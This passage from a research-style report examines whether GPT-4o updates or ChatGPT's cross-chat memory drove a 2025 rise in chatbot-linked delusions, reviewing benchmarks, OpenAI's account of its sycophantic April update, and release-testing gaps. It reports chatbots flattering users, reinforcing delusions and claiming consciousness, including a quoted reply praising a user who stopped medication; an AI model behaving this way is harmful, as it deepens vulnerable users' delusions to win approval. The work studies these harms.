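The payment column could also help to separate the two causes. From mid-April to early June, free and paying users had the same versions of GPT-4o but different kinds of memory. If cases rose equally in both groups, memory would probably not be the main cause. But the plan is known for only two of the ten people.

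James's case illustrates the difficulty. Jutla and colleagues write that OpenAI introduced cross-chat memory during the twelve weeks of his spiral, and that when he noticed it, he began to think he had helped create a sentient being. Paying users in New York, where he lived, had received the feature in April, before his spiral began. If he was a free user, he would have received the lighter version in June, partway through the spiral, which fits the account. But he may instead have been paying all along and noticed the feature late.

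The same lawyers wrote the court complaints for Brooks and Irwin, and both contain nearly identical passages linking the harm to OpenAI's April changes, so they are not two independent judgements about the cause. The dated messages and message counts are more useful. Irwin sent ChatGPT 467 messages on May 18 and 19 and another 1,460 on May 21 and 22, before his family took him to hospital on May 26.

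### Three changes in thirty days

Quarterly onset data cannot separate the effects of the March 27, April 10 and April 25 changes, which all came within thirty days. The March 27 version was available for only five days of the first quarter, so nearly all of its effect would appear in the second quarter, along with any effect of the other two changes.

Monthly data are only slightly better. Suppose 10 cases started each month before the changes, and one change permanently doubled that rate. If the cause was the March 27 version, April would have about 20 cases. If it was memory, which OpenAI announced on April 10, the higher rate would apply to 21 of April's 30 days and produce 17 cases. From May onwards, both would give 20 a month. A doubling that lasted only for the five days of the April 25 update would add fewer than two cases.

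Counts of this size typically vary by about four through chance alone, so nobody could reliably tell 20 from 17. In this example, April would need roughly 180 cases for the difference to be twice the normal random variation, but the Human Line Project reports contain only 86 onset dates across all months. The calculation also assumes that every case has the right month, that the earlier rate is known, and that everyone had access to memory from April 10.

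The delay between first exposure and a visible delusion makes it even harder to match cases to a product change. A delusion that a family notices on May 15 would have begun with the April 25 update if it took 20 days to develop, with the release of cross-chat memory if it took 35, and with the March 27 version if it took 49. All three delays are plausible, because Brooks was deeply involved within a week, while the accountant talked to ChatGPT for weeks before he became convinced that he was living in a simulation.

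Even a detailed history may not provide a single onset date. Irwin had used ChatGPT since 2023, and his lawyers describe only work and everyday planning through March 2025. By April he was discussing quantum physics with it. On May 18 he told his mother about his discovery, and eight days later he was in hospital. The delusion could have started with the April conversations, or they could reflect an ordinary interest that became delusional in May.

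Madison's case is even harder to match to one change. She began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for help with emails and expenses, and according to her family's lawsuit, her relationship with it deepened the more she used it. If her delusion grew gradually over those six months, it could have begun under the January model, accelerated under the March one and grown again with memory.

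## How much more did GPT-4o reinforce delusions than other models?

In the most realistic comparison so far, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as GPT-5. Several rival models did as badly as GPT-4o or worse. But a change in the model could explain a rise in cases in the spring of 2025 only if the March 27 version of GPT-4o was worse than earlier versions, and nobody appears to have published that comparison. OpenAI has published an account of how its next update, on April 25, became more sycophantic without the company measuring the change.

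### How training for approval changed the model

OpenAI builds an update in stages, according to its post of May 2, 2025. It starts with a base model that has learned to predict text, and trains it on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals with different weights, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it.

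The weight given to user ratings can change which reply training favors. Suppose a user claims to have overturned relativity and the model drafts two replies. The first points out the mistake and scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted user ratings. The second praises the idea and scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the correction scores higher. If user ratings make up 40% of the total, the praise scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60, and training makes such praise more common. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes a shift of this kind.

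The April 25 update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

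OpenAI has publicly blamed several factors for the update's sycophancy. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation in their New York Times investigation into OpenAI. The teams that analyzed HH, the April 25 version of GPT-4o, concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI also showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. If it did so for earlier updates too, that training also pushed the March version somewhat toward pleasing users. But the article doesn't say how much those choices influenced any one version.

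### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop the release

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, asks in-house experts to talk to the model, and checks it for safety problems. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

None of OpenAI's automated tests tracked sycophancy, and their results generally looked good. The safety checks that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested how the model answered questions about suicide and health. Little of this testing covered sincere users with false theories of physics. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

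The A/B test had the same weakness as the thumbs-up signal, since both measured whether users liked the replies. If training had made the model too agreeable, a test based on users' approval would tend to favor that fault. OpenAI went with the good results over the experts' unease and released the update.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that by April 2025 return visits had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. HH had reached user trials on its intelligence and safety scores, and it did well on return visits in those trials. Return visits are a particularly poor way to detect delusional spirals, since someone in a spiral may return every day for hours. A rise could come from satisfied users, people in trouble, or both.

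OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022 and that OpenAI's own written rules prohibited sycophancy in its models. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials went well.

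### GPT-4o against GPT-5

In the summer of 2025, the independent developer Sam Paech built Spiral-Bench, an automated test of whether a chatbot encourages delusions. Another language model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting "seeker" who may be led into delusional thinking but should not start it. It talks to the chatbot for 20 turns from each of 30 opening messages. These messages cover subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness and new scientific theories, and some are written to suggest mania or psychosis. GPT-5 then grades each of the chatbot's replies for behaviours including pushback, praise, escalation and delusion reinforcement.

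Spiral-Bench uses the API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. Most people instead use the ChatGPT website or app, where OpenAI adds its own instructions and safety filters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues therefore ran 14 of Paech's openings both on the website and through the API for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Paech co-wrote the paper, so its audit is not fully independent of his benchmark.

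Testing two models on two interfaces with 14 openings produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the website tests, research assistants at Princeton pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two of them graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. Ratings within a reply added up, so one that strongly endorsed a delusion (3) and gave a mild compliment (1) would score 4 for negative behaviour.

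| Average score per reply | GPT-4o on the website | GPT-5 on the website | GPT-4o through the API | GPT-5 through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviour | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalation | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy (overt praise) | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
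| All positive behaviour | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 5.05 |

On the website, GPT-4o scored 3.3 times as high as GPT-5 for negative behaviour. That ratio is uncertain because each model had only 14 conversations, but the difference is more than three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Praise accounts for little of the difference. GPT-4o praised users about twice as much as GPT-5, but it reinforced delusions more than three times as much and escalated about six times as much.

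GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved similarly for the first few turns and then diverged in the second half of the conversation. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o began by calming the user and recommending professional help, then "started to escalate rapidly" after about the seventh turn. The two models referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end.

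The graders often disagreed. Their scores had a correlation of 0.52 for overall positive and negative behaviour and 0.41 for individual behaviours, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the four combinations of model and interface ranked in the same order whichever human grader's scores Kirgis and colleagues used, and also when GPT-5 did the grading.

GPT-4o's score was 1.7 times as high through the API as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. ChatGPT's instructions and filters could explain these differences. A system that OpenAI announced in September 2025 could also explain them, because it can move a sensitive conversation to another model even if the user has chosen GPT-4o. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the head of ChatGPT publicly confirmed these switches late that month.

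Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October. If they ran the website tests at about the same time, GPT-5 may have written some of the replies they attributed to GPT-4o. That would also help explain why, surprisingly, GPT-4o on the website showed more positive than negative behaviour in three of the five conversations that simulated mania or psychosis. ChatGPT did not switch models this way in the spring, so the score of 7.40 may understate how badly GPT-4o behaved then.

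GPT-5 changed too. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results with those Paech had collected in mid-August from the same 14 openings. GPT-4o had barely changed, but GPT-5 had gone from roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour to the reverse, under the same API model name. OpenAI's October 3 retraining of GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress might explain this, but the researchers could not see what had changed. The threefold difference on the website therefore may not apply to GPT-5 as it was at its August launch.

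OpenAI's figures suggest that GPT-5 was already less sycophantic than GPT-4o by then. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model on a sycophancy test where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the model may do better on OpenAI's measure than on someone else's. The test also measured sycophancy in ordinary conversations, not the reinforcement of delusions.

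### A test that found no clear difference

The strongest evidence against a large gap comes from a study by psychiatrists, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 79 messages reflecting symptoms such as paranoia and grandiosity, and matched each with a similar message that had no psychotic content. On August 28 and 29, 2025, they sent all 158 to GPT-4o, the paid version of GPT-5 and the free version of ChatGPT available without an account. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version produced it.

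Psychotic content multiplied the odds of a worse rating by about 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for paid GPT-5. The 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped heavily (6 to 37 for GPT-4o and 4 to 21 for GPT-5). Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, said they had seen no difference between the two models (Dolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*). But the study doesn't establish that the two were equally safe, because GPT-5's estimate is about a third lower and the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a large one.

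The free version did worst, with a multiplier of about 43. Jutla described it as a free form of GPT-5, but according to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-5 Instant did not become the model for signed-out users until October 22. So it is unclear which model the researchers tested, and the result can't show that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o.

These findings are compatible with the Princeton audit. Shen and colleagues sent each message in a new conversation and rated a single reply, while Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed little until later in a conversation. The clinicians also tested GPT-5 before its October retraining. Jutla acknowledged that single replies may understate the problem, because many reported cases involved very long conversations.

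### GPT-4o against rival models

At least one model available in 2025 reinforced delusions more than GPT-4o did. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 simulated conversations, each with 12 user messages that a clinician wrote or checked in advance. The simulated user starts out lonely, curious or anxious, develops a delusion, then asks for help to act on it. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half of the conversations and makes innocent-sounding requests in the other half.

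GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, graded the replies. A reply scored 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it continued the conversation without confirming or denying the delusion, and 2 if it agreed or elaborated. GPT-4o-mini also counted how often the tested model suggested professional or social support, up to six times per conversation.

| Model | Delusion confirmation (0–2) | Suggestions of support (maximum 6) |
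|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 3.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 4.56 |

GPT-4o scored about two and a half times as high as GPT-5 for confirming delusions, which is close to the Princeton result. But it had only the fourth-highest score of the eight models, behind two from Google and one from DeepSeek. The test used just 16 conversations per model, and scores varied widely from one conversation to another, so the order of the four worst models is uncertain.

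Spiral-Bench ranks the models differently from the table above. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that when the benchmark launched, GPT-5 scored highest with 87 points and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4 (higher is safer). Claude 4 Sonnet, the safest model in the table, scored below GPT-4o. GPT-5's high score seems to conflict with its poor results in the August API tests that Kirgis and colleagues re-examined. This is probably because OpenAI offers developers more than one GPT-5, and most developers use a different one from the model that mirrors ChatGPT.

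In *AI Induced Psychosis*, Hua (2025) noticed the discrepancy over Claude, which did well in his own tests. Differences in test design may partly explain it. Au Yeung and colleagues fixed the user's messages in advance, so a misleading reply could not change what the user wrote next. When Kimi K2 plays the user, it responds to each reply, so a small early error can grow over 20 turns. This is closer to a real delusional spiral, but the results depend on how gullible Kimi K2 is.

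Other studies also place GPT-4o among several risky models. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested models with different amounts of conversation history and put GPT-4o in the same high-risk group as Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a broader comparison, found that every model gave people more reasons for their view than against it, with no significant trend among models released since 2024. It measured ordinary sycophancy, so a model could score average there and still handle delusions unusually badly.

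Rivals' poor results make it hard to blame a flaw found only in GPT-4o, but they don't rule out that the model contributed to the ChatGPT cases. If Gemini reinforced delusions as readily as GPT-4o, some of its users should also have fallen into delusional spirals, with the number depending on how many people talked to it at length about such ideas. The Human Line Project received far more reports about ChatGPT than about Gemini, but ChatGPT's larger audience could produce that difference even if both models carried the same risk per conversation.

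### Which GPT-4o did the researchers test?

The Princeton audit probably tested something close to the March 27 version of GPT-4o, which best fits the dates. The researchers used an API model called chatgpt-4o-latest. According to Wu, OpenAI said on March 27, 2025 that this model contained the new ChatGPT version. OpenAI's release notes list no later retraining of GPT-4o that stayed in use. OpenAI confirmed that after the rollback it adjusted the system prompt, its instructions to the model, for the GPT-4o version that remained, but said such changes have less effect than retraining.

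Other tests probably used a version from 2024. OpenAI offers developers some versions labelled by date, and the newest dated GPT-4o is from November 20, 2024. Au Yeung and colleagues used a model labelled "gpt-4o", which was probably one of these older versions. If so, their result suggests that GPT-4o was already fairly prone to confirming delusions before the 2025 changes.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) also used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o, so it must have been from 2024 as well. They took 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. For each user message, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and asked for the next reply. GPT-5.1 judged whether that reply showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion.

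GPT-4o reinforced delusions in 50.3% of the replies judged for this, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6% for the later GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1 was close to GPT-4o. This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's models became more likely to reinforce delusions, but the increase came between GPT-4 Turbo and the 2024 version of GPT-4o, too early to explain a rise in cases in 2025.

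The original replies in those chats were much worse, with delusional behaviour in 86.2%. Moore and colleagues list the difference between the 2025 versions and the 2024 one as a possible reason, but the gap doesn't establish that the 2025 versions were more dangerous. They had chosen excerpts that showed harmful behaviour, so new replies would be expected to look better even from an identical model. The original chats also used ChatGPT's system prompt and perhaps its memory, which the new test left out. And GPT-4o is known to have written only 64% of the original replies, while unknown models wrote another 26%.

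For the April 25 version, there are only reports from users and OpenAI's own description. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some replies that users posted. When one user said they had stopped their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that after an hour, ChatGPT insisted they were a divine messenger. People shared these replies because they were alarming, so they show that the model could respond this way but not how often it did.

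Some of that behaviour may have come from the model's system message rather than its training. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A test of the trained model through the API, without that message, might therefore have missed part of the problem.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the April 25 version, or one that compares the January, March and April versions of GPT-4o on the same delusional conversations. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one before the release. As of July 2025, Georgetown Law still listed the update's scores on OpenAI's internal tests as an open question. OpenAI never released a dated copy of the March version and removed chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17, 2026, so only OpenAI could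 run the comparison now, if it has kept the old versions.

### From bad replies to illness

The tests also differ from the reported cases in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Kimi K2 had instructions to be very trusting and to keep the conversation going, while a real user might lose interest or ask a friend. But the test conversations lasted only 20 turns, while Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for weeks. Kirgis and colleagues also used temporary chats to keep earlier conversations from affecting later ones, so they could not test the effect of memory.

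The main limitation of these studies is that they measure chatbots' replies, not their effects on users. No published trial appears to have assigned people to GPT-4o or another model and compared how many became deluded. If the people in the reported cases would have developed delusions anyway, a model that reinforced delusions three times as much might have made some episodes worse without causing any new ones.

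The effect on real users could also be much larger than threefold, because each reply influences what the user writes next. Suppose each reply from one model raises the odds a user gives to a false belief by 2%, and each reply from another raises them by 0.7%. After 200 replies, the first user's odds would be about 52 times as high as at the start, and the second user's about four times as high.

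## Does memory across chats make delusions more likely or longer lasting?

Cross-chat memory plausibly makes a delusion last longer, because new chats no longer start from scratch. The case that it makes people more likely to become deluded is weaker. In experiments, stored memories made several models more agreeable, but nobody appears to have tested ChatGPT's own memory on delusional conversations. OpenAI released the feature to different groups at different times, which would allow a reasonable test on real users, but no published study seems to have done one.

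### What the model receives in a new chat

A language model keeps nothing from one chat to the next, so a memory feature has to store text about the user and add it to later chats. This changes the model's input but not the model itself. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which many products use. The model receives the stored text followed by the user's new message and replies to the two together.

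OpenAI has published only an outline of how ChatGPT uses past chats. Users learned more by asking ChatGPT to print the stored text. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes getting back a long profile with four headings: how he liked ChatGPT to respond, topics from past conversations, "helpful user insights" and data about his account. The profile gave the age of his account in weeks, which would be hard for a model to guess if it were inventing the text. Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison concluded that ChatGPT keeps a summary of past chats, updates it often and inserts it at the start of each new one.

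He had already seen the effect by accident. He asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume, and it added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. ChatGPT explained that he had mentioned being there before.

Cross-chat memory made it much more likely that a false belief would carry over from chat to chat, but saved memories, the older feature, could already do this. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people who used GPT-4o. The system had created 96% of the entries without an explicit instruction from the user, and the entries covered goals, intentions and beliefs as well as facts. Some users may therefore have had a delusion stored in their saved memories before April 10, 2025.

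### How memory could feed a delusion

A hypothetical piano tuner hears a pattern in the hum of an electrical substation. In his first chat, he asks why the pitch changes. ChatGPT explains that demand on the grid varies, then agrees that his notes look like a sequence and helps him start a log. Two days later, he opens a second chat and asks for help sleeping. After a week he has doubts, so he opens a third and asks whether a substation's hum could carry a message meant for one person.

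Without memory, the second chat is only about sleep, and in the third ChatGPT tells him no, as it would tell any stranger. With memory, both chats might begin with a line such as "User is decoding a signal in the substation hum and wants to be taken seriously." In the second chat, ChatGPT might then advise him to rest so that he can keep up the log. In the third, it might cite the log as a reason to keep looking. Because he never mentioned the log in that chat, ChatGPT's recall of it could convince him that something has been listening along with him.

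The most direct harm here is that the user loses a second opinion. *The Dynamics of Delusion* reports that in real chat logs, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to sustain delusional content than its influence on the user or the user's influence on it. Memory could extend that consistency to new chats. But Willison's profile mostly described him and contained little of what ChatGPT had told him, so a summary may carry over less of that consistency than a full transcript would. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for memory failures, includes a related risk in which a model recalls its past reassurance and uses it to play down new symptoms.

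Personal details could also make a false story more convincing. Chad Nicholls, the entrepreneur whose spiral lasted about six months, had told ChatGPT about growing up in an abusive religious community. He says the chatbot then took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth, Dupré reports. The family of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man who died by suicide, argues in a lawsuit that memory let ChatGPT create a deeper intimacy with him. In his last conversation, ChatGPT referred to earlier ones about his childhood and interests.

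People without delusions have noticed the same behavior. A software engineer in Utah told ChatGPT about his divorce while planning a summer trip, and for months it steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage. Most people find this annoying, but someone who already suspects a hidden meaning in events could take it as further evidence of one.

Finally, users can take continuity between chats as evidence of a lasting being. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, notes that users often don't fully understand what a system retains. It also found that the important difference between systems is whether they store only what the user said or also their own conclusions about the user and the relationship. A user who opens a blank chat and finds that ChatGPT remembers earlier ones could easily suppose that the same being was there all along. "James", whose case Jutla and colleagues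 summarised, began to think he had helped create a sentient being when he noticed the new memory.

Losing the fresh start of a new chat can prolong an existing delusion but can't start one. A chatbot that seems like a lasting companion could do both, though testimony from a few people can't show how often this happens.

### Experiments on memory and agreement

The best evidence from real conversations comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and Penn State. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini in place of their usual one. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation. The researchers then condensed each conversation into a memory profile.

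The study measured sycophancy using ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Five models answered each story with no context, with a student's full conversation, or with the student's memory profile. An answer counted as sycophantic if it neither said nor suggested that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

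| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with memory profile (percentage points) | Change with full conversation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile of the user raised sycophancy far more than the conversation it came from. The full conversation contains more information about the user, so the model's knowledge of the user doesn't easily explain the difference. How accurately a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference either. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the answer, which came with the profile, may have raised sycophancy more than the facts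 in the profile did. If so, the harm from a memory feature depends heavily on how the company tells the model to use it.

Sycophancy rose even when the researchers gave the models a long stretch of unrelated factual conversations, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

These results make the memory explanation more plausible, but the research conditions differed from those in the delusion cases. The students were not deluded, the stories concerned everyday quarrels, and GPT-4o served only as the judge. Jain and colleagues built their own memory profiles because developers cannot access ChatGPT's memory through the API, so OpenAI's feature could be better or worse.

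In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a list of stored memories, ten on average, followed by a question whose answer should not depend on the user's beliefs. The median model gave at least one sycophantic answer on 97% of the 200 test items. When the researchers tested five of the models without the memories, the failure rate was about 30%. Models did worst on items that invited them to validate the user's identity.

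The difference between 97% and 30% is large, but 97% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those for the benchmark. The results show that some combinations can distort the answers of nearly every model, but not how often users meet them.

Newer studies come closer to the real situation but don't fully reproduce it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model ignores or updates memories when it should. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates 60 sessions between a chatbot and a user who has a mental health crisis after the first 30. It examines whether the chatbot accepts the user's word if the user later insists that all is well. A similar simulation with a growing delusion would be a good test of cross-chat memory.

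### What a long conversation does

In a long chat, the model can read the actual words of both sides, including its own, while with cross-chat memory it reads a summary. This difference matters because researchers often cite studies of long conversations as evidence about memory. Jain found that the effects can differ in either direction, since Gemini became much more sycophantic with the summary and Llama with the full text.

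The most careful study of a long delusional chat is *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, by Luke Nicholls of the City University of New York and colleagues (he is not the Chad Nicholls who described his own spiral). One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Lee talked to an early version of GPT-5 for 116 turns. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name "Anima", claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence.

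In December 2025 the researchers gave this conversation to five models as if it were their own history. Each model answered 12 worrying messages, for example about stopping medication or avoiding family, under three conditions: no history, the first 50 turns, and all 116 turns. People with psychology training scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four harmful behaviours, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and four protective ones, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

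| Model | Harmful behaviour as the history grew | Protective behaviour as the history grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rose from 0.77 to 1.50 to 2.12 | Fell from 0.71 to 0.31 to 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rose from 0.90 to 2.08 | Low, with no significant change |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | High from the start (1.65), with no significant change | Low, with no significant change |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low, with no significant change | Rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then 2.47 |
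| GPT-5.2 Instant | Fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns | Rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

With no history, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness. With all 116 turns of history, it described itself as a conscious mind that had emerged from their conversations. The fall from 2.12 to 0.77 roughly measures how much Lee would have gained by opening a new chat with no memory. The researchers tested only full transcripts, so it is unknown how much of that gain a summary of the history would cancel.

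GPT-5.2 and Claude became safer when given the same history. GPT-5.2 sometimes read Lee's messages as philosophy or metaphor when it had no history, but with the history it quoted his earlier words back to him as a sign that he relied on it too much. Claude would stop, admit that it had helped build the delusion, and urge him to call someone. So memory could in principle protect a user by letting a model connect a strange question with the sleeplessness he mentioned a week earlier. In the substation example, a safer model might have used the stored line to ask the piano tuner how he was feeling.

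The researchers could not separate the effect of the chat's length from that of its content, because Lee's beliefs grew more extreme as the chat grew longer. They collected only one reply for nearly every combination, and the scorers could tell how much history a reply had drawn on. They also used the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came before the versions people were using in spring 2025.

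Tests on real conversations also suggest that more history can make replies worse. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues found that models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of relevant replies, and in 41.1% when given another 350 earlier messages.

Long conversations are still a poor explanation for a rise in spring 2025, because they had been possible for a year, whereas cross-chat memory arrived at about that time. According to Luke Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o could take in up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) from its launch in May 2024, compared with 8,192 for GPT-4.

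### Spirals without the feature

Some people developed delusions without help from cross-chat memory. Jain and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who became convinced over a 300-hour conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. This is evidently Allan Brooks, who apparently had only saved memories when his delusion began. A conversation that long provides continuity without memory of other chats.

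The four earliest cases in the Vanderbilt hospital records also came well before cross-chat memory. Memory is clearly not necessary for a chatbot to make psychosis worse, and probably not for a delusional spiral.

Dupré notes that people have also linked mental health crises to Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI, but she doesn't say whether those users had memory switched on. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that Gemini had its own memory feature by then. A Gemini case is therefore good evidence against blaming GPT-4o alone, but much weaker evidence against blaming memory.

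Most of the known spirals probably spanned many chats rather than one very long one. The logs of the 19 users studied by Moore and colleagues contain 4,761 separate conversations, half of which had no more than 14 messages. The users' beliefs had to last through many new chats, so memory had many opportunities to help sustain them.

But a determined user can also carry a delusion into new chats without cross-chat memory. One of the 19 users asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another and kept revising it. The chatbot told the user that the text had produced "emergent behavior". For someone like this, cross-chat memory saves a little effort. It would matter more for a person who opened a new chat without intending to continue the old story, or who hoped to check whether it was true.

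### What the staggered release could show

The way OpenAI released cross-chat memory might show whether it harmed more people, which experiments on models can't. Subscribers outside Europe got it first (from April 10), then Europeans who chose to turn it on (May 8), then free users, in a lighter form (June 3). All of these groups had essentially the same versions of GPT-4o, so if memory caused delusions, onsets should have risen in the same order.

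The table below uses invented numbers, in new delusions per million users per month, to show the pattern. In this example, the spring updates to GPT-4o raise the rate by half for everyone, and full memory then doubles it. Half of European subscribers turn memory on, and the lighter version of memory raises the rate among free users by half.

| Group | Before March 27 | April 10 to May 7 | May 8 to June 2 | From June 3 |
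|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers outside Europe | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Subscribers in Europe | 20 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Free users outside Europe | 8 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

Between the first two periods, the rate triples among subscribers outside Europe and rises by half among free users. Both groups got the new model, so dividing 3 by 1.5 cancels out its effect and leaves the effect of memory, a factor of 2. If memory made no difference, the rate would rise by half in every group after the model changed and then stay level, and the same division would give 1.

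The two groups can start at different rates. Subscribers probably use ChatGPT more, so a higher rate among them before April would not be evidence against an effect of memory. But the comparison assumes that a more sycophantic model raises the rate by the same proportion in both groups, which might be false because heavy users are more exposed to it. European subscribers are therefore a useful comparison, because they also pay but had the new model for four weeks without the new memory.

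Four weeks may be too short to show a difference. If a delusion typically takes five weeks to develop, European subscribers would have been able to turn memory on before any difference appeared. The gap for free users lasted 54 days, which leaves more time for a difference to appear. OpenAI's earlier tests of the feature would make both comparisons slightly less clear.

People also change plans. Brooks, for example, subscribed soon after his spiral began. A researcher who counted him as a subscriber would conclude that he subscribed before the delusion began, when the delusion seems to have led him to subscribe. Researchers can avoid this error by classifying everyone by the plan they had on April 9, before the release.

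June 3 may be the most informative date, although free users got a weaker version of memory than subscribers. GPT-4o apparently did not change that month, so a June jump in delusion cases among free users but not subscribers would be hard to attribute to a change in the model.

The comparison needs more cases than any public collection holds. Suppose the invented rates came from one month of data on a million people in each group. That would give 20 and 60 cases among subscribers outside Europe, and 8 and 12 among free users. The estimated effect would be a doubling, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 5.6, which includes no effect. To exclude that possibility, researchers would need roughly 220 cases in the same proportions, each with an onset date, a country and a plan. The Human Line Project reports have only 86 onset dates.

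OpenAI is much better placed to make this kind of comparison, but it has not published one. It knows each user's plan, country and memory setting, and it already estimates how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The same records could show whether memory makes delusions last longer. If it does, then among people already in a spiral on April 9, those who then received cross-chat memory should have taken longer to come out of it than those who did not. Testing this requires knowing when each spiral began and ended, and the published collections rarely give an end date.

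## Could publicity and the way cases were collected have produced the cluster?

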